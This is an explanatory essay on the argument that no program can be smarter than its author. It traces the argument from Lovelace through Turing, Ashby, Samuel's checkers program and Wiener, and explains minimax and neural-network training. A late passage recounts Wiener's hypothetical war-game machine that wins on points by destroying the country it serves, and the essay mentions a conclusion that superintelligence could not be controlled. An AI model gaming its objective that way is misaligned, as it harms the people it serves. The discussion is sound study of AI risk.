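# Is machine intelligence limited by the intelligence of its programmers?

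## What is the argument that a program cannot exceed its author?

The author-limit argument is the claim that no computer program can be more intelligent than the people who wrote it, and that superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI) is therefore impossible. Its best-known precursor is a remark by Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that its designer never finished. Writers still use the argument, in whole or in part, against predictions that machines will overtake humans. It matters because several of the gravest warnings about AI concern systems far more capable than any person, and nobody would need to prepare for such systems if they could not exist.

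A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. In the simplest case, a person writes every instruction, such as "if the room is colder than 18 degrees, switch on the heating". A neural network is also a program, but most of its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, rather than a person typing them in. It repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction improves a score, such as the share of photographs the network labels correctly. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) explains that chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large neural networks trained on vast amounts of data.

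Capability here means what a system can reliably do, judged by its performance, regardless of whether it understands or feels anything. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. A program that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if it beats the world champion.

### The premises, and what "put into it" means

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

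1. A program does only what its author put into it.
2. An author can put in no more intelligence than he or she has.
3. So no program is more intelligent than its author.
4. Authors are human, and no human is superintelligent. So superintelligence is impossible.

The argument is appealing because it resembles a conservation rule, in which nothing comes out that did not go in. But what an author "put into" a program can mean what the author knows, what the author can do, or how much information the code holds. Suppose a programmer who remembers long multiplication from school writes it as a program of a dozen lines, then uses the program to multiply two fifty-digit numbers.

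It is hard to deny that authors can put no more knowledge into a program than they have, because nobody can write down a fact they do not know. But the program can give back more than its author knew, since it has just printed a product that the programmer had never seen. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If the announcement holds up, nobody at the company knew that answer beforehand either. Scientific American states that some AI systems can now discover solutions that humans had not found.

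If "put into it" refers to ability, the conclusion does follow. But the opening premise then means "a program can do only what its author can do", which restates the conclusion. The argument therefore gives someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it.

A defender might answer that the programmer could do the multiplication too, given enough time and paper. That is true, but a person could carry out *any* program by hand on those terms. At one step a second, a billion steps would take a person nearly 32 years, while an ordinary processor takes about a second. If "can do" includes work that would take decades or longer, a machine could outperform every human at every task in practice and still not "exceed" its author, so the argument would not rule out any level of machine performance.

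The remaining version of the argument is about information. The premise that a program does only what its author put in looks strongest here, at least for a program someone wrote by hand, because the machine follows only its code. But a program's capability does not depend simply on how much information it contains. The multiplication program fits on half a page and can give correct products without end, while a file of a million random digits holds far more information and does nothing. Eric Holloway, a computer engineer cited in Mind Matters' *Machines cannot take over*, makes a technical version of the argument, invoking a law under which "no combination of random and deterministic processing can increase mutual information" (roughly, how much you can learn about one thing from another). Even if the law applies to AI as he supposes, someone still has to show that a cap on mutual information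 also caps what a machine can do.

The argument is persuasive because its words change meaning along the way. Its first premise sounds like the claim that a program follows its code, and its second like the claim that nobody can write down what they do not know, but its conclusion is about ability. To be valid, the argument must keep one meaning throughout, and only reading the premises as claims about ability gives that conclusion without further premises. Read that way, the argument needs evidence that programs never do what their authors cannot.

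### Lovelace's sentence of 1843

Charles Babbage lectured on his design for the Analytical Engine in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French two years later. Lovelace translated it and added long Notes, and the combined text appeared in October 1843. In Note G, which is still quoted, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could work through a mathematical analysis but could not arrive at new truths before its users did.

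Lovelace introduced this claim as a caution against exaggerated ideas of the machine, but she also warned that people who find they have overrated something new tend to undervalue it afterward. The rest of Note G is a worked plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many areas of mathematics. The engine would repeat one cycle of operations for as long as it ran, using each number it had found to calculate the next. Whoever wrote the plan would know the rule without knowing the hundredth number it would produce.

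Even more telling, Lovelace pointed out in the Note just before it that the engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out, as long as the series of operations is known. She used the motion of the moon as an example. Astronomers had calculated some 295 coefficients describing how other bodies disturb its path. When she compared the published results, fourteen differed in sign, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She blamed mostly errors of computation, which she expected the engine to eliminate entirely, and wrote that "human brains find it difficult or impossible to work out unerringly" such results. She also speculated, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Lovelace* quotes, that the engine might compose elaborate music.

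Lovelace expected the machine to outdo human calculators, but she denied that it could originate anything, so people would have to supply its method. That is a real restriction, and it could limit the machine's performance if people were unable to write down a method for finding better methods. But Lovelace did not argue that they were unable to, and Alan Turing, answering her in 1950, pointed to machines that learn.

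A strict follower of Lovelace can deny that a machine originates anything and still grant that it plays Go better than anyone alive. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move (move 37) whose value no expert had foreseen, and Go players had to rethink parts of the game because of it. In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, still declines to call the move original. She argues that AlphaGo chose it from the moves the rules allow and never reinterpreted what was expected of it.

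### Who argues this way today

Robert J. Marks, a professor at Baylor University, gives one of the fullest recent statements of this argument in *Cannot Compute* (Salvo, spring 2023). He writes that when IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, it was "merely executing an algorithm written by computer programmers". A few paragraphs later he concludes that "superintelligence generated by AI is therefore a myth".

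Marks connects those two statements with a claim about creativity. He says the feared route to superintelligence is AI that writes better AI. He argues that this would require creativity, and that no algorithm can be creative. To judge creativity, he uses the Lovelace test from Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, under which a machine is creative only if neither its programmer nor another expert can explain its performance. Marks says AlphaGo fails the test because it "had been trained to play Go and that's what it did".

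A system that engineers had trained to write better AI software would fail the test too, even if it succeeded, because it would only have done what they trained it to do. The better software would still exist. Marks has not shown that improving software requires creativity in his sense. He also concedes that AI can do "many things faster or better than a human can", which makes it hard to use his essay to argue that AI's capabilities are limited.

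Marks mixes this argument with sentience, understanding and spirituality, which are serious but separate subjects, and closes with a psalm. His example of an experience that no code can reproduce is the taste of an orange, which has no bearing on how well a system proves theorems or breaks into a computer network. To rule out superintelligence, the author-limit argument has to be about what machines can do.

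The computer scientist Peter J. Denning argues in his recent book *Turing's Mistake* that people know how to do many things they cannot put into words. SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence* reports his view that "we do not know how to encode the embodied knowledge for skillful performance". A virtuoso violinist, for example, cannot explain to a pupil, let alone a machine, how to play beautifully. This argument sets a stricter limit than the claim that a program cannot exceed its author, because the machine gets only the knowledge its author can spell out. Denning's historical evidence is Cyc, a project that spent forty years collecting common-sense facts by hand and reached 25 million entries, but still did not produce genuine expert systems.

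Cyc is good evidence about knowledge that people write down. Denning thinks that machine learning cannot capture know-how either, but his position here is hard to reconcile with the premise that a program contains only what its author put there. According to Rambler's *Раскрыта черта ИИ, которая не даст ему сравняться с человеческим разумом*, a Russian report on the book, he expects neural networks to form their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to read. Engineers are unlikely to have put in knowledge that they cannot read.

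Other versions of the argument are shorter. Awesome Capital's blog post *Superintelligence Is Beyond Reach* (2025) calls certain human skills "non-programmable", chiefly abductive reasoning, which is roughly the ability to guess the best explanation. François Chollet, a software engineer, argues from history that no known intelligence "has ever designed anything smarter than itself", as quoted on the blog Morning Coffee. Laforte, in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, reaches a similar-sounding conclusion by defining superintelligence as something close to omniscience, which would need infinite computing power. Yet he predicts a machine equal to millions of the smartest people in a field working day and night, which most people would call superintelligence if it covered every field.

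It is harder to say how many members of the public think this way. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI systems learn to write, and Mishra (2026) analyzed the responses in *How do people think AI works?*. Only 39% chose the correct answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. A third believed that "programmers wrote down rules for how to write", and another 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. In total, 56% picked an answer in which people supply the content by hand, which is close to the argument's opening premise.

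Schoolchildren have similar ideas. *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the belief that machines have "preinstalled knowledge or intelligence" as one of three main types of misconception. *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence* (Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of learners. Some learners defined AI by programming and robotics, and some thought it could never match human creativity.

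Yet accepting the premise does not seem to lead people to the conclusion. In an older survey, *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), most subjects described AI as something people had programmed to simulate intelligence by exposing it to huge amounts of information, but 62% thought that AI could become smarter than the smartest human. These surveys measure belief in parts of the author-limit argument, and the share of people who accept all of it is unknown.

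### What it takes to rule superintelligence out

The claim that a program cannot exceed its author covers every program that anyone could ever write, on any hardware, by any method. It therefore needs a proof whose premises hold for all programs and whose steps leave no gap. A single program that does something its author cannot do would disprove the claim, even if that program were not superintelligent.

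Some critics of AI do try to prove impossibility, as the word "cannot" requires. Iris van Rooij and her co-workers present what they regard as a proof that AI with human-level cognition cannot be built in practice, according to ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose book the University at Buffalo announced in 2022, hold that such a machine is "for mathematical reasons impossible".

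Much of what is presented as this argument is doubt about how likely machines are to surpass their programmers, or how soon they might. Mukunda's column carries the line that the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn even more, which is a reason to expect progress to slow rather than stop. The University of Sydney article says that today's AI cannot make itself smarter, but that could change within months. A sceptical essay excerpted on the link blog skybrian argues against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, but grants that "none of this proves that an intelligence explosion is impossible".

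The difference between a doubt and a proof is large for anyone deciding what to do about AI risk. Suppose a good reason for doubt persuades someone to lower their estimate of the chance of superintelligence this century from 20% to 5%. That person would still have reason to test AI systems and watch how they develop. A proof would lower the estimate to zero, and people could then dismiss every danger that depends on superintelligence without studying a single system.

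Some writers use the argument this way. When researchers concluded in 2021 that humans would almost certainly be unable to control a superintelligence, Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021) raised a prior question: "But is superintelligent AI really possible?" Marks says that AI will be dangerous only through accidents or in the hands of an evil person. Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence Without Fear*.

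Even if the author-limit argument were sound, it would offer limited reassurance. Denning, who thinks human-level AI is unlikely, warns that machines may create serious dangers without ever thinking like people. A program held to its authors' level could also be as able as the best engineers who worked on it, and many thousands of copies could run around the clock.

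## Can a program do better than the person who wrote it?

Games are a good way to test whether a program can do better than its author, because the programmer can play against it and see who wins. By the end of the 1950s a checkers program was reportedly beating the man who wrote it. That program learned from experience, but even a program that chooses its moves by the same rules in every game can find moves its author would miss.

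A game-playing program finds moves by search, which means it generates many candidate moves and keeps the best by some test. The test usually relies on an evaluation function, a rule that gives each position a score. A crude one for chess or checkers counts the program's pieces and subtracts the opponent's.

### Looking ahead by minimax

The opponent will try to keep the program from reaching the position with the highest score, and a rule called minimax takes this into account. The program looks ahead some number of moves, scores the positions it reaches, and passes the scores back to the current position. Where it is the program's turn, it passes back the highest score available. Where it is the opponent's turn, it passes back the lowest, assuming the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

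Suppose the two sides have equal numbers of pieces and the machine has two possible moves. Move A captures a piece, and move B captures nothing. The opponent has two replies to each.

| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Score after the reply | Scores the machine can reach next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1: captures two pieces | −1 | −1 or +2 |
| A | A2: captures nothing | +1 | +1 or +2 |
| B | B1: captures nothing | 0 | 0 or +1 |
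| B | B2: captures nothing | 0 | 0 |

A program that looks one move ahead plays A, because A puts it a piece up and B leaves it level. If it looks two moves ahead, it finds that the opponent will answer A with A1 and leave it a piece down, so it plays B. If it looks three moves ahead, it finds that A is worth +2, because it can capture three pieces after A1 to reach +2 and can also reach +2 after A2. B is worth only 0, because the opponent can reply B2. The program should therefore play A, even though this lets the opponent take two pieces.

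The programmer could be a weak chess player who never sees more than two moves ahead. He would play B and call A a blunder. His program plays A, even though he wrote nothing about sacrifices and fully understands the rule it follows. He wrote instructions for comparing positions and passing scores back, and the program finds the sacrifice by applying them one more time than he would have.

The number of positions grows quickly with depth. With 30 options a turn, there are 900 positions after two turns, 27,000 after three and 729 million after six. No program can follow a serious game to its end this way. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries, even at three billion moves a second. A program therefore has to stop early and use its evaluation function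 to judge the positions it has reached. Samuel's program usually looked at least three moves ahead, went further while captures were pending, and never looked more than twenty ahead.

### Deep Blue and the Robbins problem

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it could have examined those 729 million positions in under four seconds. Its search was more selective than plain minimax, and its evaluation function, which its engineers tuned largely by hand, used thousands of features of a position. But it still worked by looking ahead, scoring positions and passing the scores back. None of the engineers who built it could have seriously challenged Kasparov at chess, and the grandmasters who advised them ranked well below him.

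Mathematics provides an example outside games like chess. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski and his students tried to settle the question but could not. In 1996 William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory ran a program called EQP on the problem for about eight days, and it found a proof that the equations were enough. EQP substituted equations into one another to derive new ones until it reached a condition that mathematicians already knew to be sufficient. The proof was short enough for people to check. McCune contributed a good deal by choosing the program's settings carefully and trying it several ways, but he did not know the proof beforehand.

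The mathematician Alan Turing had explained decades earlier how this can happen. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed Ada Lovelace's claim that a machine cannot originate anything, including a variant that machines can never surprise us. He replied that they often surprised him, mainly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He suggested that people who think otherwise assume that a mind which learns a fact immediately learns all its consequences. This assumption is false. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and those rules determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows whether White can. Similarly, Robbins's equations fit on one line, but the proof took more than sixty years to find.

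Turing expected someone to object that when a machine surprises us, the credit belongs to the observer and not the machine. He thought this objection led back to the question of consciousness, and he pointed out that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. The question of capability doesn't depend on who gets the credit, since programs still beat Kasparov at chess and solved the Robbins problem.

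### Beating a designer and outplaying one

A defender of the author-limit argument can accept all of this and say that Deep Blue added great speed to its builders' judgement but did not improve on that judgement. People decided what makes a chess position good, and the machine applied their criteria to 200 million positions a second.

This objection has some merit. In the small game above, the program counts pieces only because its author values them, and if pieces were worthless it would play badly at any depth. But speed and judgement are harder to separate than the objection assumes. As Samuel pointed out, the further ahead a program looks, the less the quality of its scoring rule matters. A program that could search to the end of the game would not need to count pieces at all, only to recognize a win. Judgement in a game is mostly an estimate of what would happen later, and a deep search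 gives a better estimate than the scoring rule alone. For example, the author of the small program would say that move A leaves the machine a piece down, but the program correctly gives A a value of +2.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), conceded more than this to the objector. In a 1952 paper, he asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He used "outplay" to mean that the machine arrives at a better strategy than any its designer could have given it. He excluded machines that might beat their designers merely by looking further ahead.

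Ashby thought a machine could play better than its designer. The designer builds it to vary its way of playing at random, keep whatever leads to wins and drop whatever leads to losses. He does not need to know which strategies are good, because the machine selects them by the results of its games. Conant (1981), in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, an introduction to this part of Ashby's collected papers, describes the true designer of such a machine as the person who built it together with the environment that supplies it with information.

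Four years later, Ashby addressed the author-limit argument directly in his essay *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He imagines a critic who says that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so "can do no more than he can". Ashby calls this plausible, and compares it to how a medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys might have argued that no machine can amplify a man's power, because no machine worked by a man can give out more work than he puts in. Yet one man shovelling coal can keep every wheel in a factory turning. He uses a little energy to move the coal, which then releases far more.

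Ashby wanted to do the same with selection, which he took to be the core of intelligence. His example is a man who needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. She did much more selecting than her employer, but she did it because of his smaller choice. A designer who specifies what counts as a solution and builds a machine to search for it is in the employer's position.

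The example is modest, since the employer could have looked up the number himself, but it shows where the critic's argument goes wrong. "It can select only what he made it to select" is true if it means that the designer set the standard. That doesn't mean the designer could have found the thing that meets it.

Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with the mathematician Norbert Wiener on predicting the flight of aircraft, heard Ashby present the chess idea at a conference in 1952. He objected that a random source adds no information, so it will not give the machine more than the designer put in.

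Bigelow was right about randomness. A machine that varied its play at random and never looked at the results would be as bad after a million games as after one, and a machine that tried strategies in numbered order would not need randomness. But the improvement in Ashby's scheme comes from selecting among strategies by their results. Ashby insisted that generating ideas is easy. By his calculation, the collisions of molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce, in a suitable code, a correct equation from trigonometry more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce wrong equations just as readily, and what makes a mathematician is the ability to reject those. The chess machine rejects strategies according to whether they win or lose. Whether a strategy wins depends on the game and the opponents, and a designer can write down the rules of chess without knowing which strategies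 win. Some theorems about information make Bigelow's point exact, but they are about quantities of information, not skill at chess.

The main weakness in Ashby's argument was practical. He had built a machine called the Homeostat, which tried settings from a table of random numbers until four needles came to rest at the centre of their dials. It could choose among about 300,000 combinations that nobody had examined in detail. There are far more chess strategies than that, and a machine that tried them blindly would not learn to win within its designer's lifetime. Ashby had shown that a machine could in principle outplay its designer, but someone still had to build one that improved at a real game in a reasonable time.

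### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel worked at IBM and studied machine learning in his spare time. He chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. His program looked ahead using minimax, as Deep Blue later did, but it could change its own evaluation function.

The program scored a position by adding up terms, each multiplied by a weight. One term counted pieces, with two kings worth three ordinary men. Others measured, for example, how freely each side could move and who controlled the centre of the board. Besides the piece count, Samuel supplied 38 terms. The program used 16 of them at a time and kept the rest in reserve. Samuel did not specify how much each term mattered, and in the first series of tests all 16 began with equal weights.

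The program learned by comparing two of its own scores. Suppose it scores a position at +2, with control of the centre contributing +3 and freedom of movement −1. It makes its move, the opponent replies, and the program looks several moves ahead from the new position and gets a score of +6. The second score is more trustworthy because it reflects the moves actually played and looks further ahead. The first score was apparently 4 too low, so terms that raised it, like control of the centre, should have counted for more, and terms that lowered it should have counted for less.

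Over many such comparisons, the program kept a record of how well each term's sign agreed with the direction of the error, and it set the weights from those records. If the two kept disagreeing, the program reversed the term's sign. When a term was repeatedly the least useful of the sixteen, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

The program practiced by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights, so that Alpha always faced its best version so far. After Alpha had lost three times, the program treated the losses as a sign that Alpha's adjustments were going wrong, and set its largest weight to zero to force a change of approach.

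Samuel described the play in the first seven of the initial 28 games as "extremely poor". It improved steadily over the next seven, though the machine "still played rather badly". During the third seven, some fairly good amateurs tried it and found it tricky but beatable, and by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. The learning was also erratic. At least twenty different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. After Samuel changed the procedure to make it more stable, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games against Beta, lost four and drew six.

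Samuel also tried a version that simply stored the positions it met, along with their scores. When it met one again during a search, it could use the stored score instead of a fresh estimate. If a three-move search ended on a position whose stored score came from an earlier three-move search, the program was in effect searching six moves ahead. With some 53,000 positions on tape, it opened well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. The version that adjusted its weights played weak openings but a good middle game, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

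Samuel's best-known claim about the program, made in the paper's summary, is that a computer can learn in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time" to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. The test games he describes are evidence of better-than-average play, which is enough to beat an ordinary programmer but not much more. The claim is more impressive if Samuel played well, but a program that outplays even a mediocre author refutes the argument that programs are limited by their authors' ability.

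The program also partly answers the objection about speed, because its evaluation function was not a copy of Samuel's judgement. He wrote that the "correct signs and relative weights" of its terms were "unknown and unspecified". He gave the program no standard openings and chose not to improve its game with other human advice. He could not program some ideas that experts seemed to use, because he had tried and failed to define them, and he found some useful terms more or less by accident. One of these measured how the pieces were spread about a diagonal of the board, which a checkers player would not think of doing.

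But the program could only reweight the terms on Samuel's list and combinations that he had prepared. He had found no satisfactory way for it to invent new terms. He also fixed the direction of the piece count, because that term defined the program's goal. A critic can fairly say that Samuel chose the terms and the program found better weights for them than he knew how to write down.

### The game against Nealey

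Samuel's program became famous for a win that proved much less than people thought. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM's publicity described as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a critical account of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. Nealey had not yet been state champion. He won the title in 1966, and no recognized master had ever won that event.

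Schaeffer used Chinook to check the moves. The game was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he advanced the last man guarding his back row and gave the machine a king for nothing. Nine moves later the program made a "terrible blunder" that would have let him draw, but he missed it. Nealey wrote afterward that the machine had played the ending without a misstep, and experts repeated the story for years. In a rematch by post he won one game and drew the other five. In 1966 the program played four games each against the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

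Reporters and some scientists concluded that computers had mastered checkers. According to Schaeffer, a member of Canada's main science funding council asked him as late as 1992 whether Samuel had solved the game thirty years earlier. Samuel had not, and anyone who cites the Nealey game as proof that a machine had overtaken human experts by 1962 is mistaken. But the program's losses to world-championship players don't refute the smaller claim that it played better than its author.

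### Wiener and Samuel disagree

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener attacked what he took to be the popular view, that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it. He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

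Wiener's main evidence was checkers. He said that after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, the learning machines were markedly better than the person who had programmed them. (Samuel's own figure was eight or ten hours.) Wiener conceded that the list of factors such a machine considers may be rigid and that its endgame was clumsy, but people who had played against it told him that it showed originality in its tactics and in how it weighted its strategy. He also granted that people may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does. But he worried that if understanding takes longer than the machine needs to act, it will come too late to prevent anything.

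Samuel rejected Wiener's thesis outright in a reply published in *Science* in September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or lesser ones it derives from those by rules the programmer specified. According to Samuel, anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

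This looks like the author-limit argument, but only a year earlier Samuel had announced that a computer could learn to play better checkers than its programmer. His two claims are consistent because he and Wiener meant different things by what a programmer "puts in". Wiener meant ability and foresight, so more comes out than went in when the machine plays better than its designer and makes moves he did not anticipate. Samuel meant purposes and instructions. Nothing extra came out in that sense, however well the program played, because Samuel had given it the goal of winning and written the procedure by which it changed its weights.

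Both men can be right. Samuel's reply sets no limit on how capable a machine can become, and he does not seem to have believed in one. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", which denies the danger but not the prospect. Two decades later, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener, he was still just as impatient with what he called Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". But in 1952 Wiener had thought computers would always be severely limited, whereas Samuel (1981) expected them to "invade many of the domains" that Wiener had ruled out. In another draft of the same comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel wrote that Wiener had been correct about the difficulties but had "erred in assuming that the difficult was, in fact, impossible".

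Samuel less clearly won the argument about danger. Even if a machine's intentions are only the programmer's, plus whatever follows from them by rule, Turing's point about facts applies to instructions too, because the person who gives an instruction does not see everything that follows from it. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. Samuel could correctly reply that the fault lies with whoever wrote the rules, but that would not make the machine less dangerous.

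People who quote Samuel's sentence against superintelligence are therefore using a claim about will to support a claim about ability. But a program can surpass its programmer at a task without having a will of its own. Samuel's program had only the purposes he gave it, and by his account it played the game better than he did.

### Turing's child machine

Samuel had to write 38 scoring terms before his program could learn anything. Turing had suggested putting in much less in the last part of his 1950 paper. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain has rather little mechanism and a lot of blank space, like a new notebook, and hoped that this would make a child's mind easier to program.

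The work would then consist of writing the child program and teaching it. Turing did not expect to get the child right at the first attempt. An experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. This resembles evolution but would be faster, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can look for its cause instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. The teaching would include reward and punishment, but Turing thought that these carry too little information to be enough on their own, so he wanted the machine to take orders in some symbolic language as well. He also favoured a random element, for much the same reason as Ashby, since trying things at random is sometimes quicker than going through them in order.

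Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that these learning machines are central to Turing's answer to Lovelace, not to his answer to a separate objection from mathematical logic, as some readers had thought. This reading fits the proposal, because Lovelace had limited the machine to what people know how to order it to do, and the teacher of a child machine does not know how to order what the educated machine will do. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. A defender of the author-limit argument could say that the knowledge came from the teacher instead of the programmer. But pupils can surpass their teachers, and a pupil who has several teachers and some experience of its own is not limited to what any one of them knows.

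Turing had little evidence for the idea. He had tried to teach one child machine, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also asked whether a machine could be like an atomic pile above its critical size, with one idea from outside setting off more and more ideas within instead of dying away. He offered this as a comparison, not a proof, and said that only doing the experiment could give his views satisfactory support.

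At the start of his 1959 paper, Samuel described a "neural-net approach", in which a randomly connected network would learn its behaviour through reward and punishment. He thought this approach should lead to general-purpose learning machines, whereas his own method required reprogramming for every new task. He chose his own method because the networks that anyone could then build or simulate were tiny compared with animal nervous systems, and he judged that practical devices of that kind were a long way off.

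## How does training a neural network differ from programming it?

Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights on scoring terms that he had written himself. Engineers who build a neural network write no such terms, only the procedure that adjusts the weights. In 1959 Samuel thought this approach was a long way off, but it is now the usual way to build an AI system. People therefore often answer the author-limit argument by saying that AI is trained, not programmed. They are right about where the skills come from, but this proves less than people tend to assume.

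### Training step by step

Engineers first choose an architecture, which is the arithmetic that turns an input into an output, but they leave some of its numbers, called weights, unset. The program gives the weights random values, so its first outputs are useless. It then produces an output for an example and measures the error against the right answer. Next it calculates, for each weight, how much a slight change would alter the error. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more examples. This method is called gradient descent.

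The smallest possible case has one weight, w. Its architecture is y = wx, so the program multiplies its input x by w. The training data are two pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the right output is 3 for an input of 1 and 6 for an input of 2. The weight should therefore be 3, but the program has no instruction to divide 6 by 2. It has only a rule for reducing error, and for simplicity it starts at w = 0.

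At w = 0 both outputs are 0, so the program misses by 3 and by 6. The usual measure of error is the average of the squared misses, which here is (9 + 36) / 2 = 22.5. The slope of the squared error for one pair is 2x(wx − y), which is −6 for the first pair and −24 for the second. The average slope is −15. Because it is negative, raising w will reduce the error. The program multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w, which raises w to 1.5.

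| w | Outputs for x = 1 and x = 2 | Mean squared error | Slope | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 22.5 | −15 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 and 3 | 5.63 | −7.5 | 2.25 |
| 2.25 | 2.25 and 4.5 | 1.41 | −3.75 | 2.625 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 3, and after ten steps w is about 2.997. The result depends on the step size the engineer chooses. A step size of 0.2 would bring w to 3 at once, while 0.4 would send it back and forth between 0 and 6 forever. But the engineer never typed in the final value of w. If the data were (1, 4) and (2, 8), the same code would bring w to 4.

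### From one weight to billions

When a network has more than one weight, the training program has to work out how much each weight contributes to the error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then multiplies the result by v. If u is 1, v is 2 and the input is 1, the output is 2. Suppose the right answer is 3. A small change in u affects the output twice as much as the same change in v, because multiplying by v doubles it. The slope of the squared error is therefore −4 for u and −2 for v. One step of size 0.1 moves u to 1.4 and v to 2.2, and the output becomes 3.08.

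Backpropagation does this calculation for every weight in a large network, working backward from the output to the input. Many pairs of numbers multiply to 3, and which pair training finds depends on the starting values of u and v. A network with billions of weights can reach a low error in far more ways, and nobody chooses which one training finds.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of mostly human writing. At each position in the text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 20%, the error is 1.61. If an adjustment raises the probability to 25%,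 the error falls to 1.39. Engineers run trillions of words through this process over several months, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025).

Predicting text can require many skills, because text contains sums, computer code, chess games and translations. A network that had only memorized common phrases would keep making errors on new ones, so adjustments that reduce error over a huge and varied body of text tend to favour methods that also work on new cases. After pretraining, companies usually train the model further on sample conversations and by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for results. This later training uses a different score, but an automatic procedure still sets the weights.

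### What engineers write and what they don't

| Part | Who or what sets it | In the one-weight example | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers | y = wx | Many layers of multiplication and addition |
| Objective | Engineers | Low mean squared error | High probability for the actual next token |
| Training loop | Engineers | Subtract 0.1 times the slope | A more elaborate version of the same rule |
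| Data | Engineers select it, though mostly other people wrote it | (1, 3) and (2, 6) | Trillions of words |
| Weights | Training | About 3 | Billions of numbers |

GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI published in 2019, has far more weights than the code needed to build and train it has lines. The engineer Andrej Karpathy's public teaching version, nanoGPT, defines the model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, or roughly 200,000 for every line. The same code can build the largest, which has about 1.5 billion weights, with changes to a few settings.

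Those 600 lines rely on much longer software libraries, and the companies that train today's largest models write far more code than Karpathy did. But the libraries do general arithmetic and contain nothing about French grammar or the capital of France. The number of weights doesn't by itself explain what GPT-2 can do either, because it had just as many before training, when it could do nothing useful, and training changed only their values.

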